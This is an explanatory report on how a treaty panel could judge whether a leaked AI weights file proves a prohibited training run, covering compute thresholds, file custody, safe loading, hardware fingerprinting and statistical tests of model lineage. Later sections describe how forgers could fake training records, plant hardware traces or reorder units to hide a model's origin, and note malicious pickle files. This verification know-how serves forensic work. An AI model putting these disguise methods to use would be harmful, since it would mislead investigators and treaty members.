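# Can leaked AI model weights prove that a state ran a prohibited training run?

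## What the accusation claims and what a weights file contains

An artificial intelligence model of the kind behind a chatbot is stored as a very large file of numbers, known as weights. Training is a long calculation that adjusts these numbers until the model does its task well. For the most capable models, this takes thousands of specialised chips. Several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements that would forbid training above a certain size, and most of their plans for checking compliance concern where the chips are, who owns them and what they are computing. A leaked weights file is a different kind of evidence, because it is the product of the training and comes without the machines that made it. Anyone who obtains a copy can examine it.

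Suppose such an agreement has been in force for two years. A 400-gigabyte file appears on a public file-sharing network with an unsigned note. According to the note, a laboratory of a named state trained the model last spring, in a named data centre, with five times the permitted amount of computation, and an employee copied it out. Within a day, people are running the model and find it very capable. A rival government (the accuser) presents the file to the members of the agreement and asks for sanctions. The accused state replies that it has never seen the file. The members ask a technical panel to determine what the file proves.

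A wrong answer could do considerable harm. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligent AI, has drafted a detailed agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Members would respond to a violation with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and in some cases would go on to disrupt the offending project. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes a weaker arrangement, in which no state can switch off another's chips and states comply mainly to avoid the loss of reputation that follows a violation. Under that arrangement, a convincing false accusation would inflict most of the penalty before any panel had met.

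### What the file holds and what it lacks

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, mostly multiplications and additions, and each weight determines how strongly one number in the chain affects the next. A developer who starts from scratch gives the weights random values. For a language model, the training program then feeds in a stretch of text, compares the network's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. A training run is the whole computation that turns a starting set of weights and a body of data into a new set of weights.

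Weights commonly take up two bytes each, so a file of 400 gigabytes holds about 200 billion of them, or 400 billion if the developer stored them at one byte each. The size of the file does not reveal how long the training lasted, since training changes the values of the weights and leaves their number alone. Two files of equal size can come from runs that differ a hundredfold in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. (The standard estimate needs the amount of training data as well as the number of weights, and the file gives only the number of weights.)

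Hardware is commonly measured in H100s, AI chips made by NVIDIA. MIRI estimates, in the *Summary* of its draft, that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer computers. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s, working at half their peak rate in a low-precision number format, would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during a training run. The leaked file is one checkpoint. It may be the last, or it may come from the middle of a run that continued for months, in which case producing the file took less computation than the whole run. If a panel found that producing the file took 8 × 10²³ FLOP, that would not show that the whole run stayed below 10²⁴ FLOP.

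Few models in use come straight from a single run on general text. In fine-tuning, a developer trains finished weights further, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of data. The new file gets most of its ability from the older one. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, so the new model gains some of the older one's skill without containing any of its weights. Either practice can make a model more capable than its last developer's computation alone would explain, so the leaked model's impressive performance is poor evidence of a large run.

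The file does not contain the training data, the code, or a log of the run, and nothing in it identifies its author in a way that a court would accept. Weights files often carry a few labels, such as a name or a date, but whoever holds the file can rewrite them. For a lawful run above 10²² FLOP, the MIRI draft requires a state to report in advance all of its training code, all of its training data and an estimate of the total computation. On-site inspectors from the United States and China must approve the run in writing, and the agreement's technical body can ask for checkpoints during the run. A leak supplies only one of these items, a single checkpoint that nobody vouches for.

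### What "prohibited" could mean

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit a model's abilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training, so they limit training compute instead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also uses training compute as a substitute, and describes it as only sometimes a proxy for risk.

The MIRI draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training, meaning further training of a model after its first general training, above 10²³ FLOP. Runs above 10²² FLOP need the advance report and approval already described. The draft's definition of a training run includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and it treats all further training of a model made before the agreement took effect as post-training. It counts either the operations performed, in whatever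 number format the developer used, or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found that only four set a compute limit. The MIRI draft has the lowest ban. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) would set the limit at 10²⁵ FLOP. The other two would set it at 10²⁷ and require licences from 10²⁵ upwards, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be lawful under them with a licence, though it would be a hundred times over the MIRI draft's limit. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed two tiers before any of these, with a "Moratorium Threshold" beyond which states may not develop AI systems and a "Danger Threshold" beyond which they must regulate them.

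An agreement can set a compute threshold and still leave open which computation counts towards it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes disagreement over whether a threshold should cover only the first general training or also later enhancement and the computation used to run the model. This matters for distillation, in which a new model learns from text written by an older one. The MIRI definition covers computation that optimises a model's weights, and its wording makes it at least doubtful whether that includes the computation the older model uses to write the text.

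Some breaches involve no excessive total at all. Under the MIRI draft a state would violate its obligations by

- training at, say, 10²³ FLOP without reporting the run;
- using a method that is missing from the agreement's list of approved techniques in any run above 10²² FLOP;
- keeping a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a declared facility.

Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared also ban clusters above a certain speed, 10¹⁹ operations per second in one and 10²⁰ in the other. A weights file is of little use for proving such violations. The same operations can yield the same weights whether a large cluster performs them in a week or a small one in a year, and the file does not record whether an inspector signed a form. The accuser in the scenario alleges that the training run used too many operations in total, which is the charge that weights have the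 best chance of supporting.

Whether a large training run was a breach can depend on its date. Scher and colleagues put the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. Both totals exceed the proposed ban's threshold, but both models would remain lawful because their makers trained them before any agreement existed. By the drafters' count, 50 to 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by the middle of 2025, and the weights of many are public. So even if a panel firmly established that a leaked model used five times the permitted computation, the model could still be old and legal. The limit may also change. The MIRI draft lets the head of the technical body change the thresholds immediately for thirty days if delay would pose a security risk, and Finke expects a series of increases as conditions for safe development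 are met. A panel therefore has to know which limit applied on the day of the run and whether the run was exempt, since the draft allows the technical body to authorise larger runs for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

No agreement of this kind is in force as of late November 2026. Scher and colleagues concede that theirs lacks political will, and Koopmanschap and Barten, writing in July 2026, still treat all eight texts as proposals. The nearest diplomacy is much more modest. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two presidents later agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to the US Treasury Secretary. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*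 adds that no written statement from the talks included this, and that President Trump opposes any global regulation of the technology. A separate United Nations conference on autonomous weapons ended in November with two more years of discussion and no commitment to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, though they think about five years of serious effort would change that. Until then, a state might succeed in hiding a training run. Koopmanschap and Barten find that detection from outside becomes much harder for facilities below roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that deliberate concealment might hide larger ones. A file leaked by an insider might therefore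 be the first sign of a covert project. Koopmanschap and Barten catalogue more than two dozen kinds of measure, from satellite surveillance to whistleblower protection, but they do not include the examination of weights whose owner is unknown.

### The four claims

The accusation in the scenario sounds like one statement. It contains four, and each calls for different evidence.

1. The model is real. The file holds a working, trained model with roughly the abilities described, as opposed to random numbers or a damaged copy.
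2. Its training broke the rule. On the charge made here, the computation exceeded the limit that applied to that type of run.
3. The accused trained it. In the MIRI draft a state answers for its own runs and also for those it permits within its jurisdiction, so the maker could be a ministry, a university or a private company.
4. The training took place where the accuser alleges, and after the rule took effect.

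Running the model largely settles the first claim but none of the others. The people who downloaded it ran it within a day. Either the third or the fourth claim can be true without the other, though they are easy to confuse. In ordinary commercial situations, a foreign company may rent chips in the accused state's data centres, or the state's own researchers may rent chips abroad. In the first case, the panel would have to ask whether the state "permitted" a run it may not have known about.

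The claims also depend on one another. Whether the training broke a rule depends on when it happened and who did it. Finke assumes that some states with a lesser but real capacity to develop advanced AI will stay outside the agreement, and a state that never signed has not broken it. A panel therefore cannot treat confidence in one claim as confidence in the accusation. If it were 90 per cent sure of the first claim, and 90 per cent sure of each later claim assuming the earlier ones hold, its confidence in all four together would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 per cent, which is far from proof.

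### Four explanations for the same file

The panel also needs explanations to compare the accusation with. Four cover most of the possibilities, and this report calls them A to D.

- A: a true leak. The accused trained the model in breach of the rule, and somebody copied it out.
- B: a public model in disguise. Somebody downloaded weights that were already available, altered or merely renamed them, and attributed them to the accused.
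- C: a third party's model. Somebody other than the accused trained it from scratch, and the accused gets the blame.
- D: a permitted or older model of the accused. The weights are authentic and stolen, but the run was lawful, and the story attached to the file is false.

In B and C the file is planted, meaning that somebody made, altered or mislabelled it to put the blame on the wrong party. In D the accuser names the right maker but the wrong offence. In any of the three, the accuser may be the forger, or may have received the file from the forger and believe the note.

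| Explanation | Is the model real? | Did its training break the rule? | Did the accused train it? | Are the alleged place and date right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes, but already public | Only if the added training passed the post-training limit | No | No |
| C | Yes | Yes, if the run was large enough and the agreement binds its maker | No | The date may be right |
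| D | Yes | No | Yes | The place may be right; for an older model the date is wrong |

The model is real under every explanation in the table, so even a striking demonstration that it works doesn't help distinguish between them. The panel has to look for evidence that would differ depending on which explanation is true.

Explanation B appears to be the easiest to test, because the panel can compare the file with every public model it can obtain. A match would not disprove the accusation, however, because the accused could itself have taken a public model and trained it further with, say, 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is three times the post-training limit in the MIRI draft. The panel would still need to establish how much training came after the public starting point and who did it.

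D is awkward for the opposite reason. The accused did make the weights, so every sign linking them to the accused is authentic, and a panel that concentrates on authorship will find more and more support for the accuser. Only the size of the run, its date or its authorisation can show that the charge is false. The accused holds much of that information and may hesitate to open its files to a rival.

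Under C, a third party performed a run above the limit and, if bound by the agreement, broke the agreement. The file can be good evidence of that violation, and the panel may establish the first two claims beyond serious doubt, even though the accused state is innocent. Upholding the accusation would punish the wrong state and let the actual violator keep its model and escape blame. Dismissing the file as a fabrication would also be a mistake, since the prohibited run happened. The panel cannot rule out C on the ground that nobody else has the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that, of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips counted worldwide, on the order of a million may remain unaccounted for even after further tracing.

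It is hard to say how likely each explanation is before anyone opens the file, because the panel has no base rate to start from. No limit on training is in force, so no state has yet been accused of breaking one. There is therefore no public case of planted weights in a treaty dispute, and no record of how often such files are what their presenters claim. The panel has only the file, the note, and whatever it can learn about how they arrived.

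## Securing the file and reading its format, metadata and hardware traces

By the time the panel meets, thousands of people may have downloaded the file, and some will have altered it and posted it again. The panel first has to identify exactly which file it is judging. It computes the file's cryptographic hash, a short code that a public function produces from all the file's bytes. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. The panel publishes the hash, stores the original and works on copies. Any outside laboratory can then confirm that it has the same file.

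A hash can reveal only changes made to a file after the hash was computed. If the accuser altered the weights before the panel hashed them, the hash will match the altered version. The panel therefore also needs a custody record showing who held the file, when and from whom they received it, and what they did to it. In the scenario, the file appeared on a public network. Many file-sharing networks identify each file by a hash, so a dated copy of the original listing fixes the contents as of that day. The panel can then compare the accuser's copy with copies from people who downloaded the file in the first hours. If the accuser had the file before it became public, the panel should ask how the accuser obtained it and whether the accuser deposited a hash with anyone at the time.

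A dated hash can occasionally decide the case. It shows that the weights existed by a certain day, so their training had ended by then. If that day falls before the agreement took effect, the run was lawful, whoever carried it out. A recent date proves much less, because anyone can hash an old model for the first time today.

### Opening the file safely

Loading a model can run code. Pickle, Python's standard method of saving objects, can store instructions that the computer carries out as it reads the file. Many models also come with small programs that define their architecture, because a list of settings cannot always describe a new design. Once a user sets a flag to trust this custom code, it runs with the same privileges as any other program on the machine. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) analysed around 45,000 repositories with such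 code on five model-sharing platforms. It also cites earlier reports of malicious pickle files that stole credentials or gave an attacker remote access.

Data-only formats reduce the risk but do not remove it. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) examined loading tools marketed as secure and found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let an attacker run code. They conclude that no choice of file format can guarantee safe loading. The panel should therefore use an isolated machine with no network connection, list the file's contents before loading anything, and copy the numbers into a format that stores only arrays. It should read any accompanying code as text and write its own replacement.

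Replacing the supplied code also makes the test better evidence. The supplied code could send each question over the internet to a much stronger model and return that model's answer, so even an impressive demonstration using that code would not show what the weights can do. If the weights produce capable answers when the panel runs them on an isolated machine with its own code, the ability is in the file. This establishes most of the first claim, that the model is real.

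A company could refuse a file if it lacked sufficient evidence of the file's origin, and *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes that firms quarantine such models. The panel has to examine the file even though that evidence is insufficient.

### What else came with the weights

A single set of final weights is the least informative thing that could leak from a training run, so the panel should ask whether the source copied anything else. Three other kinds of material would be useful.

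The first is the state of the optimizer, the part of the training program that sets how far each weight moves. The most widely used optimizers keep a running average of each weight's recent corrections and another of their squares. Running the model doesn't require these averages, so developers normally leave them out of a release. In a common arrangement, each average takes four bytes, and the program also keeps a four-byte master copy of the weight. A model of 200 billion weights that fills 400 gigabytes on release would then leave about 2.4 terabytes of other training state on the developer's machines.

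Somebody who had only renamed a public model (explanation B) would not have its optimizer state, but could make one by resuming training and saving the resulting averages. With settings common for language models, those averages mostly reflect the last 10 to 20 steps, so after a few hundred steps they would hold almost no trace of the forger's starting point. An optimizer state is therefore decent evidence that its holder trained the model a little, but poor evidence of a long run.

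Successive checkpoints and logs are better evidence because the panel can test them against each other. If a log records a certain prediction error at step 40,000, the panel can run the checkpoint from that step on similar text and see whether the error is about right. Each additional checkpoint gives a forger another chance to make a mistake. But researchers have already forged this kind of evidence. In a scheme called proof of learning, a trainer submits checkpoints and a checker repeats parts of the training to see whether the weights match. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) cites several papers showing that such proofs can be faked. Honest repetitions on different chips do not agree exactly, so the checker has to tolerate small differences, which a forger can exploit. The paper proposes a fix that requires the trainer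 to record rounding decisions during the run, and demonstrates it on models of up to 117 million weights, which are tiny by current standards.

Signed records would be even stronger evidence. Tan and colleagues list what a developer could record and sign at the time of a run: identifiers for the data and code, the type of chip, the start and end times, checksums of the logs, and the hash of the finished weights, which ties the record to one exact file. However, a thief is unlikely to obtain a complete set, and Tan and colleagues include forged records among the threats they consider. A signature also shows only that somebody used a particular key, so the panel would need independent evidence that the key belonged to the accused and had not been stolen.

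None of this material can distinguish a true leak from a third party's model (explanation C). A third party that trained the model from scratch would have a full set of authentic checkpoints, optimizer states and logs, and would only need to change the names in them.

### What the file shows on its face

A copy of Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives an idea of what the panel would see. The copy on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, consists of 118 files totalling 1.56 terabytes. Ninety-six hold the weights, and the others include a seven-kilobyte configuration file, several short Python programs and a description of the model. The weights files store the numbers in named blocks called tensors, each with a stated shape and number format.

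K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so its size works out to about 4.5 bits per weight, far less than the usual two bytes. Most of the weights are in the MXFP4 format, which uses four bits per weight plus an eight-bit scale shared by each group of 32 weights. In that format, the scenario's 400-gigabyte file would hold roughly 750 billion weights, nearly four times the 200 billion it would hold at two bytes each.

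| Feature | What it may suggest | What it takes to rewrite it |
|---|---|---|
| Names, dates and software versions in the configuration | Who made the model, when, and with which library | A text editor and a minute |
| Tensor names | The library that trained or last saved the model | A short renaming script, with no effect on the answers |
| Layer shapes | The family of designs the model belongs to | Some skill, and perhaps a little further training |
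| Number format | The chips the developer had in mind | A conversion program and a few hours |
| Padding of the vocabulary | How many chips shared one part of the model | A script that adds or deletes unused rows |

The panel can check part of the configuration against the model itself. The number of layers must match the tensors in the file. The tensor shapes do not determine every setting, but a wrong value for one of the others will usually make the model perform worse, so the panel can find the right value by trial. The panel cannot check the names and dates this way, so they have no value as evidence without support from outside the file.

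Layer shapes are the hardest of these features to disguise, though it can be done. Each layer computes a set of intermediate numbers, called hidden units. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) shows that anyone can reorder the units within a layer, along with their weights, without changing the model's output. A forger could also split one unit into two that each contribute half, which changes the layer's shape but not the output. A careful comparison would find the duplicates unless the forger trained the model further to blur them. Even without tampering, a match in shape between the leaked file and a public model is weak evidence, since developers often copy published designs.

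Vocabulary padding is the one place where a cluster's layout can leave a simple arithmetic trace. A language model has a table with one row of weights for each token, or piece of text, that its tokenizer can produce. Training software often adds unused rows so that the table divides evenly among several chips. Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's training library, rounds the number of rows up to a multiple of 128 times the number of chips sharing the table. GPT-2's tokenizer has 50,257 entries, so the library would make 50,304 rows if the table were on one chip and 51,200 if it were split among eight. A leaked model with the same tokenizer and 51,200 rows might therefore have been trained on groups of eight chips. However, eight-chip servers are standard worldwide, and the developer may have chosen 51,200 simply because it is a round number.

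### The Miqu leak

In January 2024 people tried to identify the maker of a leaked model from clues like these. VentureBeat reported that a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model labelled miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face on about 28 January. An anonymous user linked to it on the message board 4chan the same day. The model came close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on the EQ-Bench test. The Decoder reported that in most early tests it equalled or beat the strongest open model from the French company Mistral.

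People quickly suspected that the model was Mistral's, because its page gave the same prompt format (the way users have to lay out their questions) as Mistral's models. One researcher wondered whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". Quantizing converts weights to a less precise format so that a model can run on weaker machines. Some users thought Mistral had leaked it deliberately for publicity. These were reasonable guesses, but the uploader had chosen the name and written the page, and anyone can train a model to use another company's prompt format.

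Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked copy of an old Mistral model. He wrote this in a post that TechBriefly (2024) reproduces with the date 31 January, and added that Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Zhu and colleagues later used a statistical test to confirm the descent from Llama 2, but the model's maker was no longer in doubt by then.

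Mensch lost little by confirming the Miqu leak, and he commented on the upload page that the poster "might consider attribution". A state that would face sanctions for the same admission can be expected to deny making the model, whether or not it did. A file can also pass to other organizations before it leaks. The person who released Miqu worked for a customer of the developer, so a panel should not treat an unlikely source as a sign of forgery.

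In the thread *Might consider attribution*, a user wrote under Mensch's comment that people had already converted the leaked file's quantised weights back to 16-bit numbers several times. Another user fine-tuned one of these conversions and published the result, also on Hugging Face. A panel that received one of the later copies would have found a different hash and number format, and in the fine-tuned version different weights as well. Another user pointed out that converting back to 16 bits does not restore the lost precision. The converted weights stay clustered at the coarse steps of the earlier format, which a panel can look for, although further training gradually blurs this pattern.

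### What the weights can reveal about the cluster

The note in the scenario names a data centre. The weights could support that claim only if the hardware left a trace in them, and the most likely trace is the number format. AI chips work fastest in formats that their circuits handle directly. NVIDIA's H100 has circuits for eight-bit floating-point numbers (FP8), but the older A100 does not. Newer chips from NVIDIA and AMD handle the four-bit format MXFP4, in which groups of 32 weights share a scale. NVIDIA also has its own four-bit format, NVFP4, which uses groups of 16, so the group size in a file can suggest one manufacturer over another. Huawei designed an eight-bit format called HiFloat8 for its Ascend chips. It is more precise for numbers near 1 than for very large or very small ones, so weights rounded to it would show a distinctive pattern of spacing between values.

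None of these formats reliably identifies the training hardware. According to its description, K3 used MXFP4 from the fine-tuning stage onwards, "for broad hardware compatibility". Moonshot chose the format to suit the machines on which other people would run the model, and the file does not show which format the much longer first stage of training used. Developers can also simulate a low-precision format in software while training on chips that have no circuits for it. Forgery is even easier, because rounding finished weights to a published format takes only a short program and an ordinary server. The risk of forgery matters most for Huawei's HiFloat8 format. Huawei's Ascend chips are far more common in China than elsewhere, so an authentic HiFloat8 pattern would narrow the list of suspects, which makes it an obvious pattern for a forger to plant.

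Dimensions are weaker evidence. K3's main layers are 7,168 numbers wide, which is 56 times 128. Its 896 experts (sub-networks, only a few of which process any one token) divide evenly among 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 chips. These sizes suit NVIDIA's chips, whose matrix circuits can multiply two 16-by-16 blocks in a single instruction, but round multiples also suit other manufacturers' chips. K3's 93 layers divide evenly only into 3 or 31 groups, so the layer count does not usefully indicate how the developer spread them across chips.

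### Identifying the chip that runs a model

Several research teams have used a model's answers to identify the chip running it. Their work doesn't cover the chips that trained the model, though an accuser might cite it as if it did. Computers round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in 16-bit arithmetic. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 and then 1 gives 1. Adding −65,504 and 1 first gives −65,503, which the format cannot represent. The computer rounds it back to −65,504, and adding 65,504 then gives 0. Different chips add in different orders. Badash and colleagues multiplied the same two short lists of numbers on two NVIDIA chips and got 0 on an L40S and 0.0020 on an A100.

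In a large model these differences reach the output. Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme (2021), in *Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines*, used them to identify the hardware and software behind a neural network's predictions. Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, extended the idea to language models. They ran a model in all 18 combinations of three NVIDIA chip types, two 16-bit formats and three versions of the software for one key step. They then trained a classifier on the bit patterns in the scores that the model assigned to possible next tokens. From 256 requests, the classifier identified the right combination 83.9 per cent of the time, against 5.6 per cent for guessing. In a test of 16 combinations with software that companies use to serve models to customers, its accuracy was 99.1 per cent.

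In tests on image models, Zhang and colleagues could not use the method to tell an RTX 8000 from an RTX 2080 Ti, because the two chips did the calculations identically. They also tested whether the classifier could tell apart only four number formats, training it on some language models and testing it on others. Its accuracy ranged from 22.7 to 60.3 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

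Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, used only the text of the answers, without the scores. They tested 30 combinations of chip and software with three small models. When the model always chose its most likely next token, they identified every component correctly. When it chose randomly among likely tokens, as most chatbots do, accuracy for the chip type fell to 78 per cent at low randomness and 58 per cent at high randomness. Guessing among the three chip types would give 33 per cent. The investigator also needs working copies of the candidate systems for comparison.

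In all of these experiments, the signal comes from the arithmetic of the run being measured. If the panel loads the leaked file onto its own H100s and applies the method, it will detect H100s, regardless of which chips trained the model.

The training chips affect the weights. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same network on three types of NVIDIA chip, with the same software version and random seed, and got different results. They could see the chip's effect only because they had held everything else constant. The panel has only one set of weights, with none from the same run on another chip for comparison. To produce a comparison, it would need the original data in the original order, the code and the random seed. Without these, it cannot separate the chip's effect from the much larger effects of the data and settings. None of these papers attempts to infer the training chip from finished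 weights. Badash and colleagues can reproduce an NVIDIA chip's matrix multiplications bit for bit on an ordinary processor, but only if they already know which chip it was. Their tool could therefore help check training records that the accused hands over, but it cannot identify an unknown cluster.

Even a perfect method could probably identify only the type of chip, because an H100 in the named data centre does the same arithmetic as an H100 in any other country. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) lists short fingerprints that a test program produced on 17 NVIDIA GPU models. The RTX 3080, RTX A6000 and A40 shared one fingerprint under the same software, and the H100's fingerprint changed when the software changed.

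The published methods could help only if the leak includes outputs saved while running the model, particularly the token scores. The panel could then run the weights on different chips and see which type reproduces those outputs best. A good match would identify the type of chip the model once ran on. It would provide no evidence about training, and a forger could have briefly rented that type of chip to produce the outputs.

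## Testing whether the weights derive from a known model

Anyone can rewrite a file's names, dates and number format, but the random numbers used to start a model's training leave a pattern in the finished weights that is much harder to remove. Further training mostly preserves this pattern, so the panel can test whether the leaked model is a derived model, meaning one whose training started from another model's weights. The test requires few resources, and its result determines what the panel should investigate next.

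### What a match would mean

If the leaked weights derive from a model that anyone can download, anyone could have made the file, even if the accused published that model. A forger who wanted to implicate a state would have good reason to start from a model released by the state's own laboratories, because the link to that state's work would be real. A match with a public model fits explanation B, the public model in disguise, though the accused could also have trained a public model further.

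A match with a model that only the accused held is far more serious. Either the accused made the leaked model, or somebody stole weights from the accused and modified them. A model that a third party trained from scratch (explanation C) would not match. The match would fit both a prohibited run (A) and a lawful or older one (D).

If the leaked weights match none of the public models in the panel's collection, the panel can set aside explanation B to the extent that the collection is complete. The other three explanations remain open.

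### Why the position of a hidden unit is informative

A language model is a stack of similar blocks, and most blocks contain a layer of thousands of hidden units. Llama 3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 blocks with 14,336 units in each. In models of this type, the layer turns an input x into

f(x) = D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux)

where G and U are tables with one row of incoming weights per unit, σ is a fixed curve, ⊙ multiplies the two results unit by unit, and D holds the outgoing weights. The last step adds up the contributions of all the units, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. This is why anyone can reorder the units (the rows of G and U and the matching columns of D) without changing the model's answers.

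A unit's position therefore depends on the random starting values. If a developer trains the same design twice from different random numbers, a unit in the second model may come to resemble unit 1,207 in the first, but it would be number 1,207 only by chance. Fine-tuning changes each unit's weights slightly and leaves its position the same. If similar units occupy the same positions throughout two files, one model almost certainly descends from the other, or both descend from a third.

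Zhu and colleagues turned this observation into an independence test. Their null hypothesis, the assumption that the test is designed to refute, is that the two sets of weights are statistically independent. They treat only the starting values as random and everything else about the training as fixed. Two models that start from separate random numbers therefore count as independent, even if their developers used identical data or one model learned from the other's outputs.

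The test produces a p-value, which is the probability of seeing at least this much resemblance if the models were independent, not the probability that they are independent. To calculate it, the panel would normally have to train the same model many times to learn how much independent models resemble each other by chance. Zhu and colleagues avoid this with two assumptions about one of the models. Its starting values must come from a source that treats all units in a layer alike, and its training program must treat them alike too, so that reordering the units before training would have produced the same finished model with its units reordered. Ordinary training programs meet both conditions, but one that set each unit's learning rate by its position would not.

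Under these assumptions, every reordering of the finished model was as likely to come out of the training run as the one in the file. The panel can make as many of these equally likely versions as it wants by shuffling the units, without training anything. It measures how close the two files are as they stand, shuffles one of them T times, and measures again after each shuffle. Then

p = (1 + number of shuffled versions at least as close) / (T + 1)

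with ties broken at random. If the unshuffled pair is closer than all of 99 shuffled versions, p is 0.01. This p-value is exact, as opposed to an approximation that improves with more data.

The assumptions apply to only one of the two models, and the other can be anything. If the panel uses a published model with a documented training method as the first and the leaked file as the second, it doesn't need to trust whoever supplied the file. A forger without access to the published weights, or to something derived from them, could get a low p-value only by chance.

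### An example with four units

Suppose a layer has four units with three incoming weights each. Model B is model A after further training, and model C is unrelated.

| Unit | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, −0.2, 0.1 | 0.8, −0.3, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 |
| 2 | −0.1, 0.7, 0.4 | 0.0, 0.7, 0.5 | −0.4, −0.7, −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.3, 0.2, −0.8 | 0.3, 0.1, −0.9 | 0.6, −0.5, 0.4 |
| 4 | −0.6, −0.5, 0.2 | −0.6, −0.4, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.4, −0.3 |

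The sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights in A and B is 0.07. Swapping the first two rows of A raises the sum to 3.71. The four rows can be arranged in 24 orders, and the order in the file gives the smallest sum, so p is 1/24, or about 0.04. For A and C, the sum is 8.06, and 22 of the other 23 orders give a smaller one. The p-value is therefore 23/24, or about 0.96, which is no evidence that A and C are related.

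Shuffling takes a lot of computation, because a p-value of one in a million requires about a million shuffles, each followed by a new comparison of billions of weights. Zhu and colleagues therefore use a shortcut that needs only one comparison. They calculate the similarity of every unit in one model to every unit in the other. They then pair the units so that the total similarity is as high as possible, using a standard algorithm for what mathematicians call the linear assignment problem. If the models are related, unit 1 should pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on, whereas the pairing for unrelated models is random.

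In the example, A's units 1, 2, 3 and 4 pair with B's units 1, 2, 3 and 4, but with C's units 3, 1, 4 and 2. Spearman's rank correlation measures how far a pairing is from perfect order:

r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units and d is the difference between the two positions in each pair. For A and B every d is zero, so r is 1. For A and C the squared differences are 4, 1, 1 and 4, which sum to 10, so r is 1 − 60/60, or 0.

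Statisticians know how r behaves for random shuffles, so a formula can convert it into a p-value. Even a perfect correlation proves little with four units, but with 14,336 units, a correlation of just 0.05 would occur by chance about once in a billion comparisons. The units in one block can be shuffled independently of those in another, so Zhu and colleagues can combine the p-values from all blocks into a single, much stronger one.

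### Results on public models

Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on 21 public models that share the design of Meta's Llama-7B, which makes 210 pairs. Public documentation showed that 69 of the pairs were related. With the matching method, all 69 had p-values below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, roughly the smallest positive number that ordinary computer arithmetic can represent. The p-values of the other 141 pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as expected for independent models.

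One of the related models was Llemma, a mathematics model. The test linked it to Llama 2 even though its developers had trained it on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5 per cent as many as Meta used for Llama 2 itself. The test that linked the leaked Miqu model to Llama 2-70B gave an unremarkable 0.571 for Llama 2-70B and Llama 3.1-70B, which have the same layout but separate origins.

An innocent developer's model might falsely match another model of the same design trained on the same data. Zhu and colleagues tested this by training two such models that differed only in their random starting values and the order of the data. They compared the two at four points, the last after 18 billion tokens, and found no false match. Large developers now train on trillions of tokens, but the mathematical argument for the p-value does not depend on the length of training.

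Comparing the models' outputs would have been less reliable. CodeLlama, a programming model derived from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 in its predictions than two independently trained models did.

A panel that compares the leaked file with a thousand public models should expect about 50 p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. It should therefore set a far stricter threshold in advance. This would exclude almost no real relatives, because their p-values are so small.

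### Disguised and rebuilt models

The matching test is reliable only if nobody has reordered the units after training. A forger who wants to hide a public model's identity can reorder them without making the model less capable. Zhu and colleagues combined several ways of reordering, rotating and rescaling weights that don't change a model's answers. They applied these changes to Llama 2 and two of its derivatives, then compared the results with the original. The p-values were 0.517, 0.688 and 0.772, so the test failed to detect that any of the three was related to it. A p-value below the threshold is strong evidence that two models are related, but a high one does not show that the leaked weights are original.

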